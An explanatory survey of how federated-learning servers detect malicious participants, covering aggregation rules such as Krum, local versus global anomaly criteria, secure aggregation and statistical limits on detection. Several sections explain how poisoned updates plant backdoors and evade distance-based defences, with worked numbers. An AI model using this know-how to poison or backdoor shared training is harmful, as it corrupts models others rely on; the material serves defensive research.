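# Identifying malicious participants in distributed learning: local and global criteria, and whether an effective attack must be detectable

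## Distributed training and the two kinds of criterion

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many machines at once. Each machine processes its own share of the data and sends its result to a central server, which merges the results into a single update to the model. In federated learning, the best-known form, the data never leave the phones, hospitals or companies that hold them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" for devices that jointly train a model, such as one that predicts the next word a phone's owner will type. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in iOS 13, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

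The server has no access to the training data, only to the results that participants send. A machine under an attacker's control can send a result that damages the model or plants a hidden behaviour in it. The obvious defence is to find and discard such results, which requires a measurable difference between them and honest ones. It is not obvious that an effective attack must produce such a difference, or what the server should compare a result with to detect it.

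### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some participants (much of the literature writes "clients" or "workers") and sends them the current model, which for this purpose is a long list of numbers, w. Each participant trains the model on its own data for a while and ends up with slightly different numbers. The change is its update, u. The server then applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns all the updates of the round into one change of the shared model. The standard rule is an average in which participants with more data count for more:

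new w = w + (n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + … + nₘuₘ) / n

Here m is the number of participants in the round, n₁ is the number of training examples the first participant holds, and n is the total over all m. In the simplest version, each participant takes a single step of gradient descent, shifting the numbers a little in the direction that reduces its error fastest. McMahan and colleagues had participants take many such steps before reporting back, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

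The scale of distributed training depends on who participates. Avent and colleagues report that training on phones typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds, while training across organisations such as hospitals or banks typically involves 2 to 100 participants in total.

Averaging offers no protection against a participant that can send any update it likes. Suppose ten participants have equal weight and the model is a single number. Nine honest participants each send an update of 1. An attacker who wants the average to be −50 sends −509, because (9 − 509) / 10 = −50. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that if the server combines updates using any weighted sum with non-zero weights, one participant can make the result equal any vector. The attacker subtracts the others' weighted contribution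 from its target and divides by its own weight. It must know the other updates to hit the target exactly, but a rough estimate gets it close. In this example, misjudging the sum of the other nine updates by 3 shifts the average by only 0.3. The server could prevent the attack by giving the attacker a weight of zero, but it would have to know who the attacker is.

The weights used in the average are also a weak point. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that participants declare the sizes of their own datasets and the server cannot check them. If nine participants hold ten examples each and a tenth claims ninety, the tenth controls half the total weight, and its update need not look extreme.

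### What an attacker may do

Theorists usually assume the worst case, a Byzantine participant that may send anything, whether out of malice or because of a fault. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, such participants also know the aggregation rule and every honest update of the round, and they can coordinate. Few real attackers know that much, but theorists make the assumption because a defence that withstands such participants also withstands anything weaker. That includes data poisoning, where the attacker corrupts a participant's training data and otherwise lets the training run as normal. Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of sending a poisoned update, since bad data can affect the server only through the update. They also suspect that the Byzantine assumption is too strong for that case and that a defence built for data poisoning alone might do better.

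Malicious participants can collude within a round, by choosing their updates together, or across rounds, with earlier participants submitting updates that help later ones succeed. In a Sybil attack, a single attacker registers and controls all the colluding participants. If the pool contains hundreds of millions of phones, the server may pick a given compromised phone once or never, so an attacker who wants to take part throughout training needs to control many phones.

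Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack makes the model worse in general or stops it from learning. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour on only a few inputs. Avent and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model classifies ordinary pictures correctly but classifies a green car as a bird whenever the mark is present. Behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses is called a backdoor. Overall accuracy barely changes, so a server that monitors accuracy may not detect the attack.

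Authors define "targeted" differently. Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, while *LoMar* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022) also calls an attack targeted when it relabels handwritten 1s as 7s without any hidden mark. Targeted and untargeted goals also lie on a continuum, since an attack on a feature that happens to occur in every test picture is, in effect, untargeted.

### Global and local criteria

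A server needs something to compare an update with before it can call the update suspicious. *On the evaluation of outlier detection and one-class classification* gives the usual definitions from statistics, in which a global method compares each observation with the entire dataset and a local method compares it only with its neighbours. In a training round, a global criterion compares an update with all the updates the server received, and a local criterion compares it with a restricted reference.

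Local and global criteria can diverge widely. For example, six honest participants might fall into two groups of three, perhaps because they hold two kinds of data. One group sends updates around 0 and the other around 10. An attacker sends 5, which is also the mean of all seven updates.

| Update | Sender | Distance from the mean | Distance from the nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | honest | 6 | 1 |
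| 0 | honest | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | honest | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | attacker | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | honest | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | honest | 5 | 1 |
| 11 | honest | 6 | 1 |

The poisoned update is the closest of the seven to the mean. A server that discards whatever lies far from the mean, which is how Shi and colleagues describe a defence named FABA, would discard all six honest updates before the poisoned one. Comparing each update with its neighbours instead makes the poisoned one look the most abnormal, because its nearest neighbours are 4 away, while those neighbours have other updates at a distance of 1.

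These numbers favour the local criterion, but others favour the global one. Suppose seven honest participants send −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and three colluders all send 40. Each colluder has a neighbour at distance 0, while each honest participant's nearest neighbour is at distance 1, so a test on the nearest neighbour passes all three colluders. The global test works because the colluders lie 28 away from the mean of 12 and the honest updates at most 15. A local test can still catch the colluders if it looks at more neighbours than there are colluders, but then the server needs some idea of how many to expect.

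Colluders can also shift the global reference towards themselves. Blanchard and colleagues consider a rule that picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose eight honest participants send 0, one attacker sends 90 and a second sends 10. The first attacker's update raises the mean of the ten to 10, so the rule picks the second attacker, whose sum is 7,200 against 8,200 for each honest update. To prevent this, Blanchard and colleagues propose Krum, which leaves the most distant updates out of each sum and is therefore somewhat less global. The difference between local and global criteria is one of degree, ranging from comparison with a single neighbour to comparison with the whole round.

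Some evidence on which kind of criterion to prefer comes from outside federated learning. *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data* tested 19 algorithms on 10 datasets. Local algorithms produced many false alarms when the anomalies were global, while global algorithms performed at least averagely when they were local, so the paper recommends a global algorithm when there is no other information to go on. That default is reasonable for fixed datasets, where nobody adapts the anomalies to the test, but an attacker who knows the test can place an update where the test is weakest.

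The restricted reference can also be the sender's own past updates. In the example with two groups, suppose a participant that has sent values around 10 for twenty rounds suddenly sends 0. The new update is close to the honest ones near 0, so it passes the neighbour test, and only a comparison with the sender's history shows that it is suspicious. This comparison requires the server to recognise participants from one round to the next. Organisations that train together normally have stable identities, but phones often do not. Avent and colleagues describe a setting in which each device probably takes part only once and the server cannot address devices individually.

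Some defences avoid both kinds of comparison by giving the server a small clean dataset. The server can then check whether an update improves the model on that data, or points the same way as an update computed from it. Shi and colleagues rate these checks as more reliable than the alternatives, but somebody has to supply the clean data.

The terms "local" and "global" have several meanings in the literature. In most papers on federated learning, a "local update" is one that a participant computed on its own machine, and the "global model" is the shared one. Neither phrase refers to the type of criterion. Li and colleagues use "local" both for training on the participant's side and for a criterion that the server applies to the results. Statisticians also use the terms inconsistently. *On the nature and types of anomalies* lists several senses of locality, and in one of them any anomaly in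 a single variable is global by definition. The poisoned 5 in the table would then be a global anomaly, although only the comparison with neighbours exposes it.

### Detection, identification and their errors

Identifying the participants behind an attack generally takes more information than detecting that an attack is under way. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (2019) quantifies the difference for a setting in which the server owns the data and can give the same task to several participants, at most f of whom are Byzantine. If f + 1 participants compute the same gradient, at least one of them is honest, so any false answer produces a disagreement. This shows that something is wrong, but not who is at fault. With f more copies, 2f + 1 in total, honest answers are in the majority, and any participant who contradicts the majority is faulty.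 For example, if f = 1, the answers 7 and 3 show that one of the two participants is faulty, and a third answer of 7 shows that it is the one who answered 3.

This method doesn't work in federated learning, because only the participant holds the data needed to repeat its computation. Honest updates also differ from one another, so the server has to rely on statistical tests. These sometimes flag an honest participant (a false positive) or pass a malicious one (a false negative).

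Because attackers are usually few, false positives can outnumber true positives even when a test seems accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 honest participants and 10 malicious ones, and a test catches 90% of the malicious participants but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 9 attackers and 50 honest participants, so fewer than one in six of those flagged is malicious. A stricter threshold flags fewer honest participants but misses more attackers, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Excluding an honest participant loses its data, and those with unusual data are the most likely to be excluded. Missing an attacker may do little harm if the aim was to degrade the model by a small amount each round, but Avent and colleagues report that even a single-shot attack may be enough to introduce a backdoor.

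A server can also defend against malicious participants without identifying them. If it takes the median of the updates instead of the mean, one extreme value has little effect on the result.

### What the server can see

All these tests require the server to see individual updates, which it normally can. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists inspecting participants' updates among a server's powers, provided no secure aggregation scheme is in place. But participants have a good reason to hide their updates from the server, because updates leak private information. For example, an update to a word-prediction model can reveal which words its sender has recently typed.

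Secure aggregation hides each update with random masks that cancel in the sum. In the basic scheme from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), every pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. For example, suppose three participants have updates 7, 20 and 5, and only the last two digits of every result are kept. The first and second share the mask 30, the first and third share 85, and the second and third share 40.

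- The first sends 7 + 30 + 85 = 122, which becomes 22.
- The second sends 20 − 30 + 40 = 30.
- The third sends 5 − 85 − 40 = −120, which becomes 80.

The server adds 22, 30 and 80, gets 132, and keeps the last two digits, 32, which is the correct total of 7, 20 and 5. Each message on its own looks like a random number. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) explains that the sum is exact apart from some clipping and rounding beforehand.

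A server that learns only the sum of the updates cannot identify attackers. Updates of 10, 10 and 10 have the same sum as −470, 250 and 250, so the server cannot tell these rounds apart, and no test of single updates can work, whether global or local. The masks also do not prevent poisoning, since Bonawitz and colleagues assume participants who follow the protocol and a server that may be curious or deceitful. The server can still examine the sum or the resulting model and may conclude that something is wrong, but it cannot tell who is responsible. Participants can also attach a cryptographic proof that a hidden update stays below a certain size. This limits the damage without identifying the attackers, though Avent and colleagues considered efficient proofs of this kind an open research problem.

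This obstacle is specific to schemes that reveal only the sum of all updates. *FedGT* (2023) sorts participants into overlapping groups and reveals each group's sum. The server tests these sums and works out which participants would explain the pattern of failures. Suppose nine participants are arranged in a three-by-three grid, with each row and each column as a group. If the second row and the third column fail, the likely culprit is the participant who belongs to both. Two culprits in different rows and columns would make the result ambiguous, and the server has to detect one poisoned update in a sum of three. Participants also lose a little privacy, because the server learns more than the total.

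*Privacy-Preserving and Poisoning-Robust Federated Learning for Industrial IoT* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers but takes considerable computing time. The server calculates similarity scores without decrypting any update. The participants, including any malicious ones, then decrypt the scores and nominate the updates that pass a threshold, and the server keeps the updates that receive a majority of nominations.

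## Why an effective attack should differ from honest work

Any server that scores updates, encrypted or not, relies on what Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, call "some statistical difference" between malicious and honest participants. There is good reason to expect a difference, since an update that does harm can hardly be the same as one that doesn't. But this intuition covers three claims, and they help the server to very different degrees:

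1. If poisoned and clean updates have the same distribution, no test can separate them.
2. An attack that changes the model must differ from clean work in some respect.
3. The server can measure that respect without knowing what the right update would have been.

Claims 1 and 2 are mathematics and hold for every attack. A defence needs claim 3, which does not follow from the other two.

### Total variation distance and the errors of a test

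Any test flags some set A of possible updates and passes the rest. Let P(A) be the probability that a clean update falls in A, which is the false positive rate, and let Q(A) be the probability that a poisoned one does, which is the share of attackers the test catches. If clean and poisoned updates have the same distribution, P(A) equals Q(A) for every A. A test that catches 90% of attackers therefore also flags 90% of honest participants, and the server would do as well by picking participants at random. This proves claim 1.

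When the distributions differ, the total variation distance expresses by how much:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |Q(A) − P(A)| over all sets A

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose updates come in three sizes. Clean updates are small 50% of the time, medium 40% and large 10%, while poisoned updates are small 20% of the time, medium 40% and large 40%. A server that flags the large updates catches 40% of the attackers and wrongly flags 10% of the honest participants. No other choice of which sizes to flag gives a bigger gap than these 30 percentage points, so the distance is 0.3.

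The distance also limits how accurate a test can be. The false positive rate plus the false negative rate is P(A) + 1 − Q(A), which is never less than 1 − TV. In the example, these rates are 10% and 60%, and no test can bring their sum below 70%.

However, the distributions must cover everything the server sees, not just single updates. If ten attackers draw one number from the distribution of honest updates and all send it, each update on its own has the clean distribution, so no test of single updates can detect the attack. The server can still detect it because ten updates in the same round are identical. Claim 1 rules out detection only if all the updates, together with their senders and history, have the same joint distribution as they would without an attack.

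### One round with 100 participants

Total variation distance can measure how visible an attack is. For example, a round might have 100 equally weighted participants, 10 of them malicious. Along the direction in which the attacker wants to push the model, clean updates follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and poisoned updates follow the same curve with mean δ. The ten attackers shift the round's average by 10δ/100, so a shift of 0.5 requires δ = 5 and a shift of 0.1 requires δ = 1.

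For two normal curves with standard deviation 1 and means δ apart,

TV = 2Φ(δ/2) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a value from the standard normal curve falls below x. The distance is about 0.99 for δ = 5 and about 0.38 for δ = 1.

If the server knows both curves, a good test is to flag everything above the halfway point. For δ = 5 that point is 2.5, and the test misclassifies about 0.6% of each group. On average it catches 9.9 of the 10 attackers and flags 0.6 of the 90 honest participants. For δ = 1 it misclassifies 31% of each group, so it catches about 7 attackers but also flags about 28 honest participants. If the server removed everyone flagged, it would lose about a third of the participants in that round.

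The attack that is hard to find is also weak in any single round. Even without an attacker, the average of 100 such updates varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 0.1, so chance regularly produces shifts as large as the attacker's 0.1. Over many rounds the attack can have a larger effect, because chance shifts point in different directions and largely cancel, while an attacker can push the same way every time. Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) also warn in *SparseFed* that small deviations early in training can compound into large ones.

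### Why some difference must exist, and why the server may miss it

Claim 2 follows because participants influence the model only through their updates. If the updates over a whole training run have the same distribution with the attacker as without, then so does the final model, and the attack has had no effect.

The argument also gives a minimum size for the difference. Any test of the final model is also a test of the updates that produced it, so the updates must differ by at least as much as the models do. For instance, if a backdoor works after 90% of attacked training runs and never after a clean one, the total variation distance between the final models is at least 0.9, and so is the distance between the updates from attacked and clean runs. This holds for any aggregation rule and any attack.

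This result has limited practical use because the server can't run the test the proof suggests, which is to build the model and try the backdoor, without knowing the trigger. The result guarantees only that someone who knows the trigger could tell an attack from honest work.

Another problem is that the proof compares the attackers' updates with those the same participants would have sent if they had been honest, which the server never sees. Other participants' updates and the sender's own past updates are only substitutes. Comparing a hospital with other hospitals can mislead, because an honest one with unusual patients may differ from the rest as much as an attacker would.

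Even with a perfect reference, the server may measure the wrong thing. In an extended version of the example, each update consists of a million numbers, and honest updates vary independently in each of them with a standard deviation of 1. The ten attackers shift only one of these numbers, by 5. A server that checks only that number can separate the groups almost perfectly, with a total variation distance of 0.99. A server that measures each update's squared distance from the honest mean gets about 1,000,000 for everyone, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. The attack adds only 25 to this, so the total variation distance on this measure is below 0.01.

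Overall accuracy can also fail to reveal a targeted attack. Alsabaan, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances*, simulated ten participants jointly training a classifier for 17 classes of electrical signal. One attack cut accuracy on a single class from about 96% to nearly zero and hardly affected the other 16. A server that tests each class separately would detect the attack immediately, but if the classes are equally common, overall accuracy falls by only about 6 percentage points.

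### The parsimony argument

Since some difference must exist, the next question is what kind the server should look for. One way to predict it is to assume that attackers use no more participants, effort or change than their goal requires, which would leave a recognisable kind of signature. Papers on attacks and defences rely on parts of this reasoning more often than they state it, and the parts conflict when combined.

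An attacker can economise on participants. If m of n participants are malicious and the attacker wants to shift the average by s, each of them must deviate by

δ = s × n / m

so fewer attackers must each deviate more. The same example with 1, 10 and 50 attackers gives:

| Attackers among 100 | Deviation for a shift of 0.5 | TV | Deviation for a shift of 0.1 | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 |
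| 10 | 5 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

A lone attacker is obvious whether it produces the large shift or the small one. Fifty attackers can produce the large shift while each is no more visible than one of the ten who produce the small shift. Under a plain average, this tradeoff between the number of attackers and the visibility of each follows from arithmetic, so attackers cannot avoid it. In the special case where honest updates have a known limit on their variance, the tradeoff leads to a theorem about how much spread the attackers must add to the round.

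Experiments show the same tradeoff between the number of attackers and the size of their updates. In one attack by Alsabaan and colleagues, malicious participants trained on mislabelled data and sent the resulting updates unchanged. One attacker among ten reduced accuracy from 95.7% to 93.3%, and four reduced it to 42.67%. When a single attacker enlarged its update to override the others, accuracy fell to 5.88%, or one in 17, which is what a classifier that always gives the same answer would score if the classes are equally common. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, likewise found that a lone attacker has to enlarge its update because the other participants' updates would otherwise mostly cancel its effect.

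Malicious updates should also resemble one another more than honest ones do. Honest updates vary because the data behind them vary. Attackers who share one goal have less reason to differ, and the easiest way to run ten fake participants is to send the same update from all of them. FoolsGold, a defence that checks how similar participants' updates are to one another, relies on this. Exact copies are in principle a perfect sign of an attack, even if the copied update looks ordinary, because two honest participants will practically never send the same million numbers.

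But attackers can avoid similarity much more easily than size. The average depends only on the sum of the updates, so ten attackers whose updates add up to 50 shift it by 0.5 whether or not they all send 5. They need a large total to shift the average, but they send similar updates only for convenience. Similarity can even protect them, as it did the three colluders who all sent 40 and passed the nearest-neighbour test. Panda and colleagues found that Bulyan, an aggregation rule that discards updates far from the others, also did not remove colluders who sent identical updates.

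Finally, an attacker can alter only what the goal requires. Bhagoji and colleagues studied an attack in which one of ten participants wanted the model to classify a single picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The attack succeeded within a few rounds, and the model remained accurate on other pictures. But the poisoned update was unusual in how little it changed. It was "much sparser" than an honest one, meaning that more of its numbers were close to zero, and its numbers covered a smaller range.

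Two checks could expose this attack. The server could add each update to the model separately and measure accuracy on held-out data, which was much lower with the poisoned update. It could also compare the range of distances between each update and the others. A later variant in the same paper was designed to evade both checks and did so in almost all rounds. A narrow goal makes an update conspicuous only if the attacker leaves out the ordinary changes that honest training would have made.

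Economy of change therefore works against the other two predictions. In the formula δ = s × n / m, using fewer attackers makes each deviation larger, while aiming for a smaller shift makes it smaller. A small change also makes colluders only slightly more similar to each other. In the example with a million numbers, two colluders who share a shift of 5 in one number differ in the remaining 999,999 just as two honest participants would. The shared shift raises their cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, by about 0.000025. Chance alone moves it by about 0.001 in either direction.

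So we can predict a signature from parsimony only once we know what the attacker is short of. An attacker who has compromised two hospitals and wants to ruin a model has to send extreme updates, but one who can register thousands of fake phones and wants to change the answer to one question does not.

### Must an attacker give up effect to stay hidden?

Several papers make a stronger claim than claim 2, that an attacker can become harder to detect only by becoming less effective. Alsabaan and colleagues write that a poisoned update has less influence the closer it is to honest ones. Under a plain average, this is exactly true along the direction in which the attacker wants to move the model, since halving the deviation halves the influence.

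Their own defence, however, replaces the average with the median of each number, so an attacker loses much less of its effect by staying close to the honest updates. In the 100-participant example, ten attackers who deviate by 1 shift the median by about 0.09. If they deviate by 5, or by 5,000, they shift it by only about 0.14. Deviating by 1 therefore achieves nearly two-thirds of the greatest possible effect.

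When four of ten participants carried out the mislabelling attack, accuracy was 90.85% with the median and 42.67% without a defence. This is good evidence that the median works against that attack when all participants' data come from the same distribution, as they did here. The experiments varied the number of attackers but not how closely they imitated honest participants, so the results are not evidence about concealment.

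Joshi, Upadhya and colleagues (2023), in *DISBELIEVE*, deny the trade-off between damage and closeness to honest updates, at least where closeness means straight-line (Euclidean) distance. They designed an attack whose updates stay close to honest ones and still do severe damage. They tested it with four malicious participants out of ten, against three defences that treat distance from the other participants, or extreme values, as suspicious. The table reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing.

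| Defence | Chest X-rays, no attack | Chest X-rays, attack | Skin lesions, no attack | Skin lesions, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOS (gives outliers less weight) | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Krum | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Trimmed mean (drops extreme values) | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The attack left two of the three models worse than guessing on the chest X-rays. It was weaker against the trimmed mean on skin lesions, where an older attack did slightly more damage.

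These results are strong evidence that Euclidean distance is the wrong thing to measure, but they do not contradict claim 2. Two models can be equally far from the honest average while one is a little better and the other much worse, because the direction of a change matters as well as its length. There were also many attackers, so each could deviate less. In the 100-participant example, 40 attackers need to deviate by only 1.25 each to shift the average by 0.5, for a total variation distance of about 0.47. All the malicious participants also sent the same update, which a search for duplicates would have revealed.

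In *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured both the effect and the concealment of their attack, VagueGAN, which trains malicious participants on blurred, noisy imitations of their own data. They measured effect as the accuracy that the shared model lost. To measure concealment, they compressed each participant's model to two numbers and took the distance between the centre of the honest models and the centre of the poisoned ones; a smaller distance meant better concealment. Noisier data increased both the damage and the distance, and they concluded that effect and concealment are "mutually exclusive".

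That conclusion holds for different settings of one attack, but the paper's own figures show that it fails when one attack is compared with another. On pictures of clothing, with a fifth of the participants malicious, simple mislabelling lowered accuracy from 87.97% to 86.01% and VagueGAN lowered it to 85.87%, which is practically the same damage. A defence that looks for outliers among the compressed models found on average 3.5 of the 4 mislabelling attackers but only 0.6 of the 4 who used VagueGAN. A second defence, which compresses the models differently, found 2.9 and 0.2. An attacker who switches from mislabelling to VagueGAN therefore becomes much harder to detect without doing less damage.

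Still, VagueGAN left a signature that the older defences did not check for. The imitation data hardly changed over time, so each malicious participant kept sending nearly the same model. Sun and colleagues measured how far each participant's models differed from their own average over 80 rounds. In one run, the four attackers scored between 0.9 and 1.4, and the sixteen honest participants scored between 3.3 and 8.3. A defence built on this measure found 3.9 of the 4 attackers on average.

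That comes close to claim 3, with two reservations. The defence needs at least one participant that is certain to be honest, such as the server training on its own data, so it still relies on some knowledge of the right answer. It also depends on the attacker using the same generator throughout, and Sun and colleagues accept that an attacker who varies its method might escape. Some of the same researchers have since proposed such an attack. In *PCDM*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) again describe effect and concealment as inversely related, but claim that in tests against eleven defences their new method does more damage than earlier ones and produces fewer statistical anomalies.

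A server can also create a trade-off for attackers itself. Panda and colleagues assert that attackers will "necessarily" move in different directions from most honest participants, and their defence, SparseFed, exploits this without testing individual participants. It shortens every update above a set length, averages the results and then changes only the k model parameters with the largest accumulated updates. Honest participants reinforce one another on the parameters that matter for the shared task. An attacker who needs to change other parameters must make those changes large enough to rank in the top k, which the length limit prevents.

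The experiment simulated 100,000 devices, 2% of them malicious, with about two attackers in a typical round. The attackers wanted the model to misclassify 500 chosen pictures. They succeeded on 100% of these with the limit on length alone, 44.6% with the trimmed mean, 36.2% with Bulyan and 4.6% with SparseFed. This supports the assertion about directions for the attacks in the experiment, though an attacker whose goal involves the same numbers as the honest task would not face the same obstacle. SparseFed also lowered accuracy in runs without any attacker, from 90.0% with no defence to 87.0% when it changed 50,000 numbers per round and 79.8% when it changed only 1,000.

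## Distance from the majority: Krum and the room left by honest variation

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum in 2017. It was the first aggregation rule with a proof that training can tolerate a minority of Byzantine participants, and researchers still use it as a baseline. Honest participants all estimate the same quantity, so their updates should lie close together, and an update close to most of the others is probably safe to use. How safe depends on how close together the honest updates are. In a model with a million parameters they are far apart, and a malicious update at the same distance can do a lot of damage.

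### How Krum scores an update

The server receives n updates and assumes that at most f of them are Byzantine. It scores each update in three steps:

1. It calculates the squared distance to every other update, which is the sum of the squared differences over all d numbers in the update.
2. It keeps the n − f − 2 smallest of these squared distances.
3. It adds them up.

The server then applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

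There are n − f − 1 other honest updates for each honest one, so it has enough close neighbours for a low score even if every attacker is far away. Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so each score depends on at least f + 1 neighbours. For an attacker, at most f − 1 of these can be other attackers, so at least two are honest. The three colluders who all sent 40 passed the nearest-neighbour test, but Krum would give each of them a score of 4,334, compared with 19 for the honest participant who sent 0.

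Here is a round with six updates of two numbers each. One participant is malicious, so each update's score uses the three updates closest to it. The table gives the scores for two choices by the attacker.

| Update | Sender | Score if the attacker sends (−2, −3) | Score if the attacker sends (2, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | honest | 7 | 3.25 |
| (1, 2) | honest | 11 | 7.25 |
| (2, 4) | honest | 17 | 15.25 |
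| (4, 2) | honest | 14 | 10.25 |
| (3, 1) | honest | 9 | 5.25 |
| varies | attacker | 116 | 2.75 |

The squared distances from (2, 2) to the other honest updates are 1, 4, 4 and 2, and the squared distance to the attacker's update is 41. The three smallest add up to 7, the lowest score in the column, so the server applies (2, 2), which is close to the honest mean of (2.4, 2.2).

In the last column the attacker has the lowest score, so the server applies the poisoned update. This does little harm, because (2, 1.5) is 0.8 from the honest mean, closer than four of the five honest updates.

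Although the score uses neighbours, it uses so many that Krum acts as a global criterion. With 100 participants and f = 10, it compares each update with 88 of the other 99. In the earlier example, with two honest groups around 0 and 10 and an attacker at 5, Krum uses four neighbours. Each honest update has only two others in its group, so its score must also include two updates from outside the group. The lowest honest score is 85 and the attacker's is 82, so Krum picks the attacker, as a comparison with the mean would.

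### What the proof guarantees

Blanchard and colleagues' proof doesn't cover that failure, because it assumes that honest updates are independent and identically distributed. Each update is a random estimate of the same vector g, the true gradient, which points in the direction where the model's error changes fastest. This assumption is reasonable if every participant draws its examples at random from one pool of data, but much less so if the participants are hospitals or phones that each hold their own data.

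Under this assumption, Krum's average output points roughly the same way as g, whatever the attackers send. More exactly, its inner product with g is at least (1 − sin α)‖g‖², where

sin α = η × √d × σ / ‖g‖

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, σ is the standard deviation of honest updates in each coordinate, and η is a factor that depends only on n and f. The result holds only if the right-hand side is below 1. Blanchard and colleagues also bound how widely the output can fluctuate, and they conclude from the two properties that training converges.

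The hardest case in the proof is when Krum picks an attacker's update. An honest update has f + 1 non-neighbours, and at least one of them is honest because there are only f attackers. Any attacker among the honest update's neighbours is at least as close to it as that honest non-neighbour. This bounds the honest update's score in terms of distances between honest updates, and the winner's score can't be higher. The winner must then be close to the honest updates among its own neighbours, and so not too far from g, which limits the damage an attacker can do even though the proof doesn't establish who the attacker is.

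The condition is also hard for honest participants to meet. With 51 participants and 12 attackers, η is about 23.5, so the typical error of an honest update, √d × σ, must be less than about 4% of the gradient's length. Participants can reduce their error by averaging over more training examples, but the error falls only with the square root of the number of examples. If the error from a single example is typically as large as the gradient's length, each participant needs more than 550 examples per round. The condition also becomes harder to meet as training goes on, because the gradient shrinks near a minimum while the noise may not.

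Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure robustness in a way that avoids this condition. They take the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average, divide it by the variance of the honest updates (their mean squared distance from that average), and ask how large the ratio can get in the worst case. They apply this to Krum, in a version that counts one more neighbour, and to Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates instead of using only one. Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum, but Bareilles and colleagues were the first to prove it robust. For 51 participants and 12 attackers, their formulas give these limits:

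| Rule | Worst-case ratio is at least | Worst-case ratio is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.44 | no general limit |
| Krum | 1.79 | 8.42 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging the best 39 | 1.78 | 5.35 |

The upper limit for Krum is slightly tighter than the 8.67 that follows from the earlier analysis in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023).

No rule can bring the ratio down to zero. Suppose 39 participants send 0 and 12 send 1. If the attackers are the 12 who sent 1, the honest average is 0. But they could also be 12 of those who sent 0, in which case the honest average is 12/39, or about 0.31. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so no rule can return the honest average in both.

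All these limits are multiples of the variance of the honest updates. If honest updates typically lie 1,000 away from their average, a ratio of 1 allows an error of 1,000.

### The √d margin

Honest updates lie that far from their average once a model has a million parameters. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) analyzed how an attacker can exploit this distance. In the simplest version, honest updates vary independently in each of d coordinates, with a variance of 1.

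- Two honest updates differ in each coordinate by a random amount with variance 2, so the squared distance between them is about 2d.
- A vector exactly at the honest mean has no noise of its own, so its squared distance from each honest update is only about d.
- If the attacker takes that vector and moves one coordinate by γ, the squared distance becomes about d + γ².

The poisoned vector is no further from honest updates than they are from one another if d + γ² ≤ 2d, so γ can be as large as √d. For d = 1,000,000, the attacker can move one coordinate by 1,000 standard deviations. Among the million numbers in an honest update, the most extreme is typically about 5 standard deviations from the mean.

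Colluders can deviate even further by sending identical updates, which are at distance 0 from one another and so have lower scores. With 51 participants and 12 attackers, Krum uses 37 neighbours. Each attacker's neighbours are the 11 other attackers and 26 honest participants, so its score is about 26(d + γ²), while an honest score is about 37 × 2d. Krum therefore selects an attacker's update as long as γ is below about 1.36√d, or 1,360 in the example. With the most attackers Krum permits, this limit rises to about √f × √d.

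Euclidean distance can't distinguish a huge disagreement in one coordinate from small disagreements in all of them, as in the earlier example with a million numbers, so Krum can miss a displacement of 1,000 standard deviations in a single coordinate. The attack doesn't contradict Krum's proof, since training may still converge as the proof guarantees. But a neural network has many points at which training can settle, and some of them are useless models.

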